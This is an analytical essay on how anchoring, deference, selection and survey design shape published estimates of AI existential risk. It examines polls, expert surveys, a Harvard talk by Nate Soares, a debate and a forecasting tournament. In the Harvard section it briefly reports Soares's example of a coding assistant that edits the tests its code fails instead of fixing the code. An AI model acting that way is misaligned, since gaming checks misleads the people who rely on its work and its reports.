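*Judgment under Uncertainty* (Tversky and Kahneman, 1974) describes the classic demonstration of anchoring. Participants watched a wheel of fortune stop at a number between 0 and 100. They said whether the percentage of African countries in the United Nations was higher or lower than that number, then estimated the percentage by moving up or down from the wheel's number. The median estimate was 25% in the group that started from 10 and 45% in the group that started from 65. Paying participants for accuracy did not reduce the effect.

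The two random starting numbers differed by 55 and the median estimates by 20, so more than a third of the gap carried over into the answers. The participants had seen the wheel spin and had no reason to think the number meant anything.

An anchor can also come from a person's own unfinished calculation. High-school students had five seconds to estimate a product written on a blackboard. The median answer was 2,250 for 8 × 7 × 6 × 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 and 512 for the same numbers in ascending order. The correct answer is 40,320. The students presumably multiplied the first few numbers and then adjusted upward too little.

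Tversky and Kahneman also use anchoring to explain why people overestimate the chance that every event in a series will happen. In one study, most people preferred to bet on drawing seven red marbles in a row from a bag that was 90% red (a 48% chance) than on drawing one red marble from a bag that was half red. People who estimate only the total probability of an AI catastrophe could likewise anchor on the probability of one step, such as companies building superintelligence, and set the total too high, which is the error Carlsmith warned of.

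### When it makes sense to move

Moving towards another person's estimate is reasonable if that person knows more, but a random number, such as one from spinning a wheel, should get no weight. Suppose a patient guesses that an operation has a 50% success rate, and the surgeon says 95%. If their errors are independent, the best weighted average weights each estimate in inverse proportion to its error variance. If the surgeon's variance is a ninth of the patient's, the surgeon's estimate gets nine-tenths of the weight, and the patient's revised estimate should be 90.5%.

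Without a record of past errors, nobody can calculate how much weight a well-known person's estimate of AI catastrophe deserves. An experiment could still separate anchoring from deference. Organisers could show the figure 40% to three random groups, telling the first that it came from spinning a wheel, the second that it came from an unnamed researcher, and the third that it came from someone famous. Any shift in the wheel group would be anchoring, and any further shift in the other two would be deference, though the experiment would not show whether that deference was deserved.

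In 2024 Geoffrey Hinton, who won that year's Nobel Prize in Physics for his work on neural networks, said that his own estimate of the existential threat was above 50%, but that he did not give that figure because other people thought the threat was lower. After taking account of the opinions of everyone he knew, he arrived at 10 to 20%.

Both of Hinton's figures are sincere, but a survey that doesn't specify whether respondents should adjust for other people's opinions can produce a misleading average. Suppose one researcher's own view is 60% and four colleagues each think 5%, for a mean of 16%. If the first researcher defers and reports 16% while the others report their own views, the mean drops to about 7%. If all five defer, the mean is still 16%, but they appear to agree perfectly. Hinton's public 10 to 20% already takes his colleagues' opinions into account, so colleagues who later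 move towards it are partly deferring to their own earlier opinions.

### One column for many different events

PauseAI, which campaigns for a halt to the development of the most powerful AI, ranks well-known people's estimates from highest to lowest in its *List of p(doom) values*. It warns that people define doom differently and often give no time horizon, but it still puts all the estimates on one scale, together with survey averages and risks such as being shot in the chest or playing Russian roulette. One round of Russian roulette with a six-chamber revolver, about a 17% chance of death, is listed between the estimates of Lina Khan and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei.

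*AI Experts on Catastrophe Scenarios*, on the website for Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, quotes experts at more length, which makes it easier to see what each number refers to.

| Person and year | Event | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Shane Legg, 2011 | Human extinction or suffering within a year of roughly human-level AI | "Maybe 5%, maybe 50%" |
| Paul Christiano, 2023 | Most humans die within 10 years of someone building powerful AI | 20% |
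| Paul Christiano, 2023 | Humanity irreversibly damages its future within the same 10 years | 46% |
| Victoria Krakovna, 2023 | AI kills Krakovna herself before 2100 | About 20% |
| Yoshua Bengio, 2023 | AI "turns out catastrophic" | About 20% |
| Emad Mostaque, 2024 | AI wipes out humanity, with no time limit | 50% |
| Dan Hendrycks, 2023 | "p(doom)", with no definition | Above 80% |

Christiano's 20% assumes that someone builds powerful AI. Krakovna's doesn't, and it also includes disasters in which AI kills her but most people survive. A list of only names and numbers would make Christiano, Krakovna and Bengio appear to agree. Such a list could just as fairly give 46% for Christiano, and two years earlier it would have given about 20% for Hendrycks.

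Hinton's reported estimate varies even more by source. TechSpot quotes him giving a 10 to 20% chance that AI will "take over", which he called "just a wild guess". The Conversation reports the same range as his estimate of the chance of human extinction within three decades. *If Anyone Builds It* quotes only his figure of more than 50% and omits the lower one that takes account of other people's views.

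An interviewer can also supply the number. One interviewer said his own p(doom) was more than 10% and less than 90%. Jan Leike, who then led alignment research at OpenAI, replied that he would probably give the same range, and lists now credit him with "10–90%". He may have held that view already, but we can't tell from the transcript what he would have said if he had spoken first.

The choice of people matters too. Everyone quoted on the book's website had signed the Center for AI Safety's statement on extinction, so the site doesn't quote Yann LeCun, a deep-learning pioneer who considers AI less likely than an asteroid to wipe out humanity. The page also opens with the 48% of AI researchers who gave extremely bad outcomes at least a 10% chance in 2022, rather than the 38% who did in 2023.

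The website itself expresses doubts about p(doom). It criticizes people in Silicon Valley for trading the numbers "a bit like baseball cards", and says a single figure hides whether someone thinks humanity can't prevent a catastrophe or merely won't. It adds that even a 5% chance of killing everyone should be cause for extreme alarm. But in an experiment with the American public, hearing that experts say 5% seems to have made people less alarmed.

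### When experts' 5% was reassuring

AI Impacts' *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument* describes four polls from 2024, which the organisation calls "small and scrappy". About 570 Americans took part, 500 of them in the main poll. They estimated the probability that very advanced AI, if humanity develops it, would cause extinction or substantially disempower humanity. Each person then read one of eleven arguments, rated how compelling it was from 1 to 5, and estimated the probability again. To give their estimates, some typed a number, some moved a slider and some pressed a button for a range, such as 5–25%.

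Before reading an argument, people gave a mean of 24% and a median of 11%. The median respondent may have pressed the button for 5–25%. When calculating changes, AI Impacts treated each range as roughly its geometric mean (the square root of the two ends multiplied together), which is 11.2% for 5–25%. People with buttons also gave substantially lower answers than the others. AI Impacts suggests that seeing options for "<1%" and "1–5%" made low answers feel more acceptable.

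In the main poll, 20% of people raised their estimate after reading an argument, 15% lowered it and 65% kept it the same. The average rise was about 1.3 percentage points, excluding a control argument. People who answered with sliders moved more in both directions, probably because it is hard to set a slider to the same spot twice, so some of the movement was noise.

Estimates rose most after arguments that familiar human processes could get out of hand: people given far more power might choose futures others would find catastrophic, AI could help people develop other dangerous technologies, and events could become too fast for humans to control. Arguments that AI systems would compete with humans as a new species or as more capable agents came next. The arguments that ranked lower were that nobody understands how AI systems work inside, that AI will intensify competition, and that anything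 with very large effects is risky.

The control argument said only that AI might contribute substantially to music production. It ranked third from last for raising estimates but third for how compelling people found it. People may have found it convincing as an argument about music, so those ratings are a poor guide to whether an argument changed anyone's view of the danger.

An appeal to expert opinion did worst of all the arguments in the survey, and estimates fell on average after people read it. *Ten arguments that AI is an existential risk* gives a published version, in which the people best placed to judge, such as AI researchers and forecasting experts, "frequently put substantial credence (e.g. 0.4% to 5%)" on extinction or similar disempowerment. A reader quotes the survey's version as giving only the 5%. Two readers separately suggested that estimates fell because most people had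 started above 5% and the experts' figure pulled them down.

This explanation fits the starting median of 11%. It also fits the reaction of a reader of AI Impacts, who thought an argument that mentions a 5% risk clearly wasn't meant to show that catastrophe was likely. But the fall in estimates need not be due to anchoring, since someone who guessed 24% and then learned that specialists say 5% would have a good reason to lower their estimate.

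One counterargument that AI Impacts published alongside this argument is that most of these expert groups have no demonstrated skill at forecasting, and none has shown any at forecasting speculative events more than five years ahead. Showing this counterargument to a random half of readers could help separate the two explanations, because it should weaken deference but leave anchoring largely intact. A simpler check is whether, in the existing public data, people who started below 5% moved up. If they moved down as well, they may just have disliked being told what experts think.

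There may be too little data to favor either explanation. If AI Impacts divided the 500 people evenly, only about 45 read each argument. If 35% of them changed their estimate, that is about 16 people, so a few people could easily change an argument's place in the ranking.

Counterarguments had a clearer effect. In the first poll, where they appeared below each argument, 21 people lowered their estimates, 7 raised them and 12 left them unchanged. After AI Impacts removed the counterarguments, estimates rose on average.

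Another reader proposed replacing the experts' 5% with the views of named people, such as Hinton, Bengio and Elon Musk, and including LeCun for contrast. If the public gave higher estimates after seeing Hinton's figure and lower ones after seeing LeCun's, that would show that well-known people's numbers affect the public. Specialists might react less, because they have already thought about the subject, or more, because they care about those people's opinions.

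### Forty-four answers in 2021

In May 2021 Rob Bensinger, who worked at MIRI, sent two questions to about 117 people working on long-term risks from AI. The recipients included MIRI's researchers, people who had recently left OpenAI, and staff at OpenAI, DeepMind, Open Philanthropy, the Future of Humanity Institute and the Center for Human-Compatible AI. Forty-four people, or about 38%, replied.

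Both questions asked for the probability that the future would have drastically less value than it could have had. In one, the cause was humanity not doing enough technical AI safety research, and in the other, it was AI systems not doing what the people deploying them intended.

| Cause of the lost value | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|
| Too little technical safety research | 20% | About 30% |
| AI systems not doing what their deployers intended | 30% | About 40% |

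Neither question mentioned extinction. One respondent pointed out that a future far better than the present could still have "drastically less" value than the best possible one. The question about research asked people to imagine an enormous effort as the alternative, such as ten thousand top researchers working for 200 years, so someone who expected a disaster that even this much research couldn't prevent should have given a low answer. One respondent gave 20% for the research question and 90% for the other, explaining that technical research was necessary but not sufficient.

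Reading the second question differently could change an answer a great deal. One respondent who gave 50% said they would give about 15% on the most plausible narrow reading. PauseAI nevertheless ranks the mean of the 44 replies among individuals' p(doom) figures. It labels the mean "AI Safety Researchers", although some respondents worked on strategy or governance.

Bensinger warned that respondents who had followed a debate on the Effective Altruism Forum might have anchored on a prediction he repeated there. The prediction was that at least 80% of safety researchers at five organisations would put a risk much like the one in his first question above 10%. He decided to run the survey after that debate. He also warned that respondents might have known he considered the risk high and shaped their answers to please him. He could see at least some of their names, which he removed before publishing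 the results.

His prediction was too high. Among safety and strategy researchers who said they worked at one of the five organisations, 11 of 19 (58%) gave an estimate above 10%. The debate may still have raised some answers, but it can't have brought the group into line with what he said there.

Social pressure could also have pushed public estimates down. A reader who kept a database of existential risk estimates found that the survey's results were about fourth highest out of roughly 15, although many of the earlier figures came from people at the same organisations. Different definitions might explain the high ranking. Another reader suspected that people avoid giving high numbers in public so as not to seem weird, and had noticed doing something similar when discussing how soon transformative AI might arrive. Hinton habitually gave 10 to 20% in public when he believed more than 50%.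 If such understatement is common, anchoring on well-known people's figures could make a survey's results too low.

### The 2026 summit

The Centre for Effective Altruism surveyed people attending its 2026 Summit on Existential Security, a small event for leaders in reducing existential risk. The results, from February 2026, cover the 59 respondents who agreed to share their answers publicly. Their median probability of "human extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100" was 25%, and the mean was 34%. Answers ranged from 5% to 95%, and nine people gave at least 70%.

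The question did not name AI as the cause. Most respondents probably had AI in mind, but one wrote that most of their probability came from the wider effects of technological progress, such as nuclear war after a collapse of civilisation. Another put extinction below 10% and thought permanent disempowerment might not make the future bad. So the 25% is not strictly an estimate of AI risk, and even less an estimate of extinction from AI, though people often compare it with such estimates.

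Jan Kulveit, an AI safety researcher, objected that the organisers had invited people partly because they shared a set of ideas, told them to read memos by some of the most prominent people who held those ideas, polled them, and then presented the results as the views of leaders in the field. He guessed that the people invited represented about 30% of thinking on existential risk and AI safety.

His main target was the survey's questions about priorities. Widely read memos had called for more work on preventing people from using AI to seize power, and 43 of the 59 respondents wanted more resources for that work. The memos could have affected the risk estimates too. A respondent who had just read about a permanent dictatorship might count one as "permanent human disempowerment", while someone who hadn't might think only of AI taking control.

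An organiser accepted that the effect was real but thought Kulveit had exaggerated it. Many attendees had probably answered before they engaged with the memos and before the full agenda came out, though the organiser didn't have complete data on this. The organisers had highlighted some memos at first but soon ranked them by attendees' votes, and attendees strongly upvoted memos on risks from AI that obeys its users. Those votes may reflect genuine interest, but ranking by votes also gives popular memos more readers, as it does with comments on LessWrong.

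### How selection could produce 25%

Selection alone might explain the summit's high estimates, and the 2023 survey of AI researchers suggests how large its effect could be. Suppose that only the more worried half of those who answered the general version of the survey's extinction question had gone to the summit. Their median estimate would have been at least 19%, because at least a quarter of all respondents gave 19% or more. Their mean would have been between 27% and 32%, because the overall mean was 16.2% and the less worried half all answered between 0% and 5%.

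These figures are close to the summit's median of 25% and mean of 34%, though the comparison is rough because the two questions differ. The similarity shows that anchoring isn't needed to explain the summit's results, but it doesn't rule anchoring out.

A useful start would be to compare the estimates people submitted before the memos appeared with those submitted afterwards. If the two sets are similar, the memos probably had little effect. But people who answer early may differ from those who answer late, so it would be better to ask everyone before sending out any reading and again at the end. Comparing each person's two answers removes differences between people, as long as the organisers keep the first answers private.

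Even a clear change would not show whether people had anchored on a number or learned from an argument. To find out, organisers could give a random half of attendees a memo with its author's p(doom) and the other half the same memo without the figure. With 59 people whose answers vary as much as those at the summit, chance would typically produce a gap of about six points between the means of the two halves. Only a gap of 12 points or more would be convincing, so the experiment would need more people or a comparison of how far each person's estimate moved.

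None of this would detect influence from years earlier. Someone who heard Yudkowsky's estimate as a student may have held it ever since, and would give the same answer before and after any memo. Researchers would have to record people's estimates when they first encounter the field, then follow both those who stay and those who leave. If those who stay estimated 25% when they arrived and those who leave estimated 5%, selection explains the difference. If both groups started at 5% and only those who stayed rose to 25%, something they encountered in the field changed their minds.

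Organisers of a single event can run a quicker test by questioning the audience just before and just after it hears a speaker. If the organisers of a forecasting tournament show people earlier estimates, they can collect a first answer before doing so.

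## A live audience before and after a talk: Harvard, March 2026

On 11 March 2026 Nate Soares spoke at Harvard about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, and about 180 people came. He talked for 13 minutes. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, then questioned him for about 35 minutes, raising counterarguments he had gathered from colleagues, and the audience asked questions for another 13. People could scan a code to take the same anonymous survey before and after the event. The two men published the results in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*. The first survey drew 129 replies and the second drew 113. Soares and Kestin could match the answers of 89 people who took both.

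The main question was the general version of AI Impacts' question about extinction or disempowerment, with one added instruction: "Assume that companies developing AI technology proceed largely unimpeded by external intervention." Respondents chose one of seven bands. To calculate averages, Kestin and Soares treated each answer as the midpoint of its band.

| Band | Label shown to respondents | Value used in averages |
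|---|---|---|
| Under 5% | Very unlikely or impossible | 2.5% |
| 5–20% | Unlikely | 12.5% |
| 20–40% | Possible but unlikely | 30% |
| 40–60% | Roughly a coin flip | 50% |
| 60–80% | More likely than not | 70% |
| 80–95% | Very likely | 87.5% |
| Above 95% | Near certain | 97.5% |

### What the added instruction does

The instruction is to estimate the risk if nobody restrains the companies, which can be far from a person's overall estimate. A listener might put the risk at 60% without intervention and 10% with it, and think intervention has an even chance of happening. Their overall estimate would be 35%, but they should answer 60%.

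A talk can move the two figures in opposite directions. Soares wants governments to stop the development of superintelligence. The Tech's *Nate Soares makes the case against artificial superintelligence* (2026) reports that he told the audience this would be easier than stopping the spread of nuclear weapons, because the necessary chips depend on fragile supply chains. If the same listener leaves thinking that the risk without intervention is 70%, but that intervention now has a 70% chance of happening, their survey answer rises from 60% to 70% while their overall estimate falls from 35% to 28%. Soares described himself as an optimist and complained that people overlook the "If" in the book's title, so he may well have wanted listeners to react this way.

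### A 20-point rise in the median and a 6-point rise in the mean

After the event, 54 of the 89 people chose the same band as before, 29 chose a higher one and 6 a lower one. The median answer moved from the 40–60% band to the 60–80% band, which the paper reports as a rise from 50% to 70%. The mean rose less, from 50.5% to 56.9%.

The 50% and 70% figures are midpoints of answer ranges, so nobody could choose them directly. As with the AI researchers' rounded answers, one person can change the median. If 44 of the 89 people answered 60% or more before a talk and 45 did so afterwards, the reported median would rise by 20 points. The number of people who answered 40% or higher rose by only seven, from 51 to 58.

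The bands distort individual changes too. A listener who goes from 59% to 61% is recorded as moving 20 points, while a change from 41% to 59% isn't recorded at all. Someone could cut their estimate from 4% to 0.004% without leaving the lowest band. Someone whose estimate is exactly 20%, 40%, 60% or 80%, the round numbers people tend to give, could choose either of two bands. If the AI researchers in the 2023 survey had used this scale, their median of 5% would have become 12.5%.

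But people crossing nearby boundaries can't explain the whole rise in the mean. The midpoints of neighbouring bands are 10 to 20 points apart. If everyone who changed their answer had moved one band, the mean could have risen by at most (29 × 20 − 6 × 10)/89, or 5.8 points. It rose by 6.4, so at least one person moved two or more bands, which requires a real change of at least 15 points.

The starting mean is more questionable. The midpoints of the seven bands average exactly 50%, so people choosing bands at random would produce a mean close to this audience's 50.5%. The audience was not choosing at random, because 61% chose the same band both times and chance would give about one in seven, though some may have remembered their first answer. But people with no firm view could easily have chosen the middle option, "roughly a coin flip".

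### Newcomers moved most

The second survey also asked how much people had heard or read about the arguments before that day.

| Familiarity before the event | People | Higher | Same | Lower | Change in mean (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 9 | 6 | 0 | +12 |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 12 | 16 | 3 | +10 |
| A great deal | 32 | 7 | 24 | 1 | +3 |
| Expert level | 10 | 0 | 8 | 2 | −4 |

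The remaining person had heard nothing and gave a higher answer afterwards. Estimates did not differ significantly by familiarity before the event, but afterwards people with less familiarity gave higher estimates.

Kestin and Soares suggest that the experts may have got more out of the counterarguments, such as the idea that language models might grasp human values more readily because they learn from human writing. But this explanation rests on only two experts who changed their minds, both of whom lowered their estimates. If experts who change their minds are equally likely to raise or lower their estimates, two out of two would lower them a quarter of the time. The experts were also self-described.

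The question about familiarity came last, so the talk may have affected the answers. A listener who arrived thinking they knew a moderate amount might have realised during the talk how little they had known, and ticked "a little". If the people who learned most also raised their estimates most, this would exaggerate the difference between newcomers and everyone else. Asking about familiarity on arrival would have avoided the problem.

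### Why the estimates might have risen

Chance is a poor explanation for the 29 rises and 6 falls. Kestin and Soares calculate that this result is 3,734 times more likely if each change has a 29 in 35 chance of being upward than if both directions are equally likely. But that ratio would be the same whatever had caused the rises.

The arguments may have persuaded them. Soares said that developers grow AI systems through training instead of designing them, and that training instils drives that only roughly match what people want. His example was a coding assistant that changes the tests its code is failing instead of fixing the code. Only people new to this argument have a reason to revise their estimates because of it, which fits the table. But newcomers would also be the easiest people to sway by means other than argument.

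One of those is the speaker's standing. Harvard University's advertisement for the event, *Harvard Science Book Talk* (2026), called Soares and Yudkowsky "two of the field's earliest researchers", and Harvard's Division of Science lent the talk some authority by hosting it. Listeners may have deferred to Soares without weighing what he said. But many of them would have seen the advertisement before they took the first survey, so their first answers probably already included part of this effect.

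Listeners may also have wanted to please him. The organisers told participants that they would compare views before and after the event, and anyone who had enjoyed the evening could guess which result the speaker would welcome. Anonymity removes the fear that Soares, Kestin or a colleague will find out who answered what, but listeners could still answer out of politeness, gratitude or a wish to help a cause, since an anonymous answer counts as much towards the published average as a signed one. Kestin and Soares accept that anonymous polling reduces social pressure but can't eliminate it.

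The last possibility is that unimpressed people were less likely to take the second survey. The paper compared each person's answers before and after the talk, so it left out 40 of the 129 people who answered beforehand. If all 40 had kept their original estimates, the mean rise across the 129 would be about 4.4 points instead of 6.4. For falls to equal rises, 23 of the 40 would have had to lower their estimates and none raise them, but only 6 of the other 89 lowered theirs. Missing replies could therefore have inflated the rise but are unlikely to explain all of it.

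The two people on stage also measured the event's effect. Soares co-wrote both the book and the paper. The paper discloses his role and reports both means and medians, but its abstract gives only the medians. An outside organiser would have had less reason to prefer the larger number.

### More confidence without more accuracy

Average confidence rose from 2.72 to 3.02 on a five-point scale, and the share of people who felt "very" or "completely" confident rose from 17% to 28%. Confidence rose most, by 0.8 points, among people with a little prior familiarity. People who raised their estimates also tended to become more confident, which Kestin and Soares take as a sign that these people had really changed their beliefs.

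They may have, but a sincere change can still be a mistake. If a sceptic had given a talk in the next room, and his listeners had lowered their estimates to 10% and become equally confident, the two audiences couldn't both be closer to the right answer. The students in Zurich who saw one another's guesses also became more confident, without a significant gain in collective accuracy. The top option on the Harvard scale described a "firm, unchangeable view", so a high score partly measures unwillingness to reconsider.

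### A debate with both sides on stage

In Toronto on 22 June 2023, Yoshua Bengio and the physicist Max Tegmark argued for the motion that AI research and development poses an existential threat, and Yann LeCun and the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell argued against it. Munk Debates' *Artificial Intelligence Debate* (2023), the organiser's results page, records a three-point swing against the motion and names LeCun and Mitchell as the winners. A reader of Karl von Wendt's *Did Bengio and Tegmark lose a debate about AI x-risk* copied out the organiser's full tally, which was 67% in favour before the debate and 64% after.

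Munk Debates (2023) announced that "only 3 percent" of the audience had changed their opinions. That confuses the net swing with the number of people who switched. The same swing would result if 20% of the audience had moved against the motion and 17% towards it. At Harvard, where the researchers could match each person's answers from before and after the talk, the share who raised their answers exceeded the share who lowered them by 26 percentage points, but 39% had changed their answers. Intelligence Squared, another debate series, has recorded individual switches since 2012, according to *Winning a Debate*.

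The Toronto result is also uncertain because, according to von Wendt, the voting system failed at the end and the organisers collected the final votes by email, with an unknown number of replies. If 50% of the motion's supporters and 57% of its opponents replied, support would drop from 67% to 64% without anyone changing their mind.

Even an accurate count would not show that LeCun and Mitchell had argued better. If 9% of each side switched, the motion would lose 6 points and gain 3, ending at 64%, because it had more supporters to lose. In *Why Refuse To Debate*, on Overcoming Bias, Robin Hanson describes a similar pattern in 27 debates from another series, where the side that started behind almost always gained. He suspects that giving a view half of the time on stage makes it seem more plausible. A debater writing for Econlib after winning a debate himself called the voting method "deeply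 flawed", because someone defending a position that nobody holds at the start cannot lose. This drift towards the middle can't explain the Harvard result, where the average started in the middle and rose.

The two events differ too much to show that audiences become more worried after hearing one worried speaker but don't change their views after hearing both sides. Toronto listeners voted on whether the risk passed a threshold, but the motion didn't specify one, so someone whose estimate fell from 60% to 15% could vote for it both times.

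### Testing the explanations

A better study would recruit people for a science talk without naming the subject, then randomly assign them to one of four sessions. One group would hear the case that AI threatens humanity, another would hear the case against, and a third would hear both in random order. A control group would hear about something unrelated, to show how much answers change just because people answer twice. Everyone would type a percentage instead of choosing a range, once assuming no intervention and once without that assumption. Someone with no stake in the result would run the surveys.

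If the case for worrying about AI catastrophe raised estimates as much as the case against lowered them, an audience's answer after a single talk would depend heavily on which speaker the organiser had invited. That is plausible, since Open to Debate found across 119 of its debates that people changed their minds more on science and technology than on politics and economics. The group that heard both talks would show whether the order mattered. If people ended up more worried when the worried speaker came last than when that speaker came first, they would be giving extra weight to whoever they had just heard.

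Researchers could separate the effect of the speaker's status from the effect of the argument by having an actor deliver the same script to two more groups, telling one that the speaker heads a research institute and the other that the speaker is a student.

A commenter on Overcoming Bias proposed measuring opinions a week or a month after a debate. By then the audience's wish to please the speaker should have faded, especially if someone else emails the survey. People may also have forgotten the talk, so the follow-up should ask them to restate its main arguments. If those who remember the arguments have returned to their old estimates, the arguments probably weren't what had moved them. Paying everyone to complete the last survey would help avoid the missing votes that were a problem in Toronto.

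The Harvard figures suggest that individual changes had a standard deviation of roughly 14 points. With that much variation, such a study would need about 85 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a six-point difference. Detecting a three-point difference would take about four times as many.

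## The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament ran from June to October 2022. People with opposing views first answered alone and then argued for about four months, with prizes for arguing well, whereas people at Harvard answered the same questions before and after an hour with one speaker. In the tournament, superforecasters estimated a 0.38% chance of extinction from AI by 2100, and AI experts estimated 3%.

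The 169 participants were 80 superforecasters and 89 experts on AI, biological threats, climate, nuclear weapons or existential risk in general. Two analysts sorted the applicants by their publications and work history, and a third person settled disagreements.

### From private answers to mixed teams

Participants worked through 59 questions, many with several dates. The institute later counted 172, apparently by treating each date and part as a separate question. In the first stage, everyone forecast alone and wrote down their reasons. In the second, superforecasters and experts joined separate teams, read their teammates' reasoning and revised their forecasts. For the third stage, the organisers merged teams so that each included both superforecasters and experts. In the last stage, each team read another team's summary of its arguments, and members could revise their forecasts again.

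Because the organisers collected private answers first, they could measure how far each later stage moved people. A shift in the second stage might only show that people follow their own side. A shift in the third would be more interesting, because most superforecasters then had to answer an expert's objections for the first time, and vice versa.

The organisers rewarded persuasive written reasons as well as good forecasts. They could compare forecasts with outcomes for questions about the next few years, but used reciprocal scoring for anything after 2030.

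### How reciprocal scoring works

For each long-range question, participants gave their own probability and predicted what the superforecasters and the experts would say. Their reciprocal score depended only on those two predictions.

Suppose two participants, Mira and Paul, answer the question about extinction from AI by 2100. The actual medians are 0.38% for superforecasters and 3% for AI experts. The score is the sum of the squared errors in percentage points, so lower is better.

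| | Own estimate | Prediction for superforecasters | Prediction for experts | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mira | 10% | 1% | 6% | 0.62² + 3² = 9.4 |
| Paul | 0.2% | 0.5% | 4% | 0.12² + 1² = 1.0 |

Paul wins easily. Mira would have scored 9.4 whatever her own estimate was, so she had no reason to move her 10% towards the crowd. She also had no direct reward for thinking hard about whether 10% was right.

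In an earlier version of the method, forecasters give just one number. Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021), in *Reciprocal Scoring*, put skilled forecasters into two separate teams and paid each person according to how close their answer was to the other team's median. The hope is that each forecaster will reason that the others are skilled and so will try to find the truth, which makes the best guess at their answer also the best guess at the truth.

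The paper illustrates this reasoning with three imaginary forecasters, Anna, Bob and Charlie, who must say how many people pandemics will kill in the next century. They can answer zero with no effort, 100 million after a quick search, or 500 million after serious modelling, and they win a prize only if all three answers match. If all three say zero, nobody gains by switching, so laziness can be a stable outcome. But if Anna always does the serious work, and Bob and Charlie know that one of the three does, their only way to win is to do the work too.

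This solution assumes that everyone who works hard reaches the same answer. The assumption is reasonable for a long calculation but poor for the risk of extinction from AI, because people can study that question for months and still disagree widely. In that case, Bob's best strategy is to work out what Anna believes.

The paper's more general model shows how far this could distort a forecast. A forecaster cares about the truth with weight *α* and about matching the others with weight *π*, which grows with the size of the prize. If she thinks the truth is *t* and expects the others to average *m*, her best answer is (*αt* + *πm*)/(*α* + *π*). When *t* and *m* are equal, she reports her belief. Suppose instead that she thinks the risk is 2%, expects the others to say 10%, and cares three times as much about the prize as about the truth. She will report (2 + 3 × 10)/4 = 8%, so the prize leads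 her to repeat most of the others' error if they are wrong.

Karger and his co-authors recommend using forecasters with strong track records, so that nobody expects the others to be biased. They also recommend large teams, so that nobody holds back information because the other team might lack it. If each of 50 people has an independent 10% chance of finding an obscure article, the chance that all of them miss it is 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5%. Neither remedy corrects a mistake that all good forecasters share, and no forecaster has a track record of predicting extinction.

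The tournament's version partly avoids the problem, because Mira can report 10% as her own view and still predict that others will say less. But the problem returns if analysts later give more weight to people with good reciprocal scores.

### Tests with oil prices and Covid deaths

The main evidence for the method comes from an experiment in June 2021. The sample, after exclusions, was 1,284 people recruited online. They forecast ten quantities for the end of that month, including the price of oil, the temperature in Sydney and the number of Covid cases in New York. The researchers randomly assigned them to three groups. They told the first that the most accurate forecasters would win $100, the second that the prizes would go to those whose forecasts were closest to those of a panel of superforecasters, and the third that a lottery would decide the winners.

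| Basis for the prizes | Median error score (lower is better) |
|---|---|
| Accuracy | −0.53 |
| Closeness to the superforecasters | −0.52 |
| Lottery | −0.34 |

The first two groups did about equally well (*p* = 0.40), and both clearly beat the third. A second measure, based on each person's whole range of forecasts, slightly favoured the group rewarded for accuracy. So paying people to predict good forecasters' forecasts made them about as accurate as paying them to be right, at least over periods of less than four weeks.

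Reciprocal scoring worked because the panel of superforecasters was good. The panel scored −0.87, much better than any of the three groups, so forecasts that moved towards the panel's became more accurate. The experiment shows that reciprocal scoring can get people to make an effort, but not what happens when the panel is wrong.

The second study in the same paper comes closer to that. In August 2020, two teams of proven forecasters predicted US deaths from Covid as things stood and under 13 different policies. The teams did not communicate, but their rankings of the policies had a correlation of 0.83. Later research supported parts of the ranking, such as the low position of contact tracing, but gave less support to the three-week stay-at-home order, which the forecasters had considered the most effective single policy.

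The forecasts of total deaths were far too low. The median forecast for 2020 was 280,000, but just under 379,000 people died. For 2021 the median was about 110,000, but nearly 317,000 people had died by the end of September. Independent teams could therefore agree and still be wrong, and a forecaster who correctly expected 400,000 deaths in 2021 would have lost money by saying so.

Some forecasters knew they could exploit the rule. Of the 19 who completed an anonymous survey afterwards, 12 said they had always reported exactly what they believed. Seven said they had treated their own team's median as a good guide to the other team's, even if it was objectively inaccurate.

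### Estimates for AI by 2100

Participants in the tournament answered separate questions about catastrophe (AI killing more than 10% of people within five years) and extinction (fewer than 5,000 survivors). The table also shows results for the 20% of each group with the best reciprocal scores.

| Median by 2100 | Superforecasters | Best-scoring superforecasters | AI experts | Best-scoring AI experts |
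|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe from AI | 2.13% | Below 2.13% | 12% | 3% |
| Extinction from AI | 0.38% | 0.088% | 3% | Below 0.38% |

The experts' median was 5.6 times the superforecasters' for catastrophe and 7.9 times for extinction, so most of the disagreement was about whether AI would kill hundreds of millions of people at all. Dividing each group's extinction median by its catastrophe median gives a rough idea of how likely the group thought such a catastrophe was to go on to kill almost everyone. The result is 18% for superforecasters and 25% for experts, not a large difference.

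The definition of extinction shaped the arguments. Several teams wrote that an AI would struggle to find everyone and would have little reason to try. One pointed out that two million people live in the Sahara and that uncontacted tribes number about ten thousand people, twice the tournament's threshold for extinction. These are good reasons to give a low probability of extinction, but not of disempowerment.

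Superforecasters and experts differed in their estimates, but both groups gave AI the largest share when the organisers asked them how to divide an extra $10,000, or the time of 100 new researchers, among the threats.

### 0.38%, 0.225% and 1%

Some summaries give 0.225% as the superforecasters' estimate of extinction from AI. This is the tournament median for the 78 superforecasters who also answered a closing survey, and it is two-fifths lower than the median for the full group. Leaving out a few people can change a median that much when the answers around the middle are far apart. For example, if the 39th, 40th and 41st lowest of 80 answers were 0.2%, 0.25% and 0.5%, the median would be 0.375%. Removing any two of the 40 highest answers would lower it to 0.225%.

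The closing survey also asked about extinction by 2100 if AGI arrives by 2070. Superforecasters gave a median of 1%, more than four times 0.225%, and AI experts gave 6%. The question, as the organisers quote it, asked for the probability of human extinction without specifying AI as the cause. In the tournament itself, superforecasters had put extinction from all causes at 1%, and experts had put it at 6%. Respondents who read the closing question literally may not have raised their estimates at all, so the 1% median may not mean that superforecasters would worry much more if they expected AGI sooner.

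The organisers' margins of error are also easy to misread. For extinction from any cause, the upper end of the superforecasters' 95% interval was about twice the lower end, which one reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement found surprisingly narrow. Another replied that the interval showed where the median of similar forecasters would probably fall, not how unsure each forecaster was. The interval also doesn't account for errors the whole group shares.

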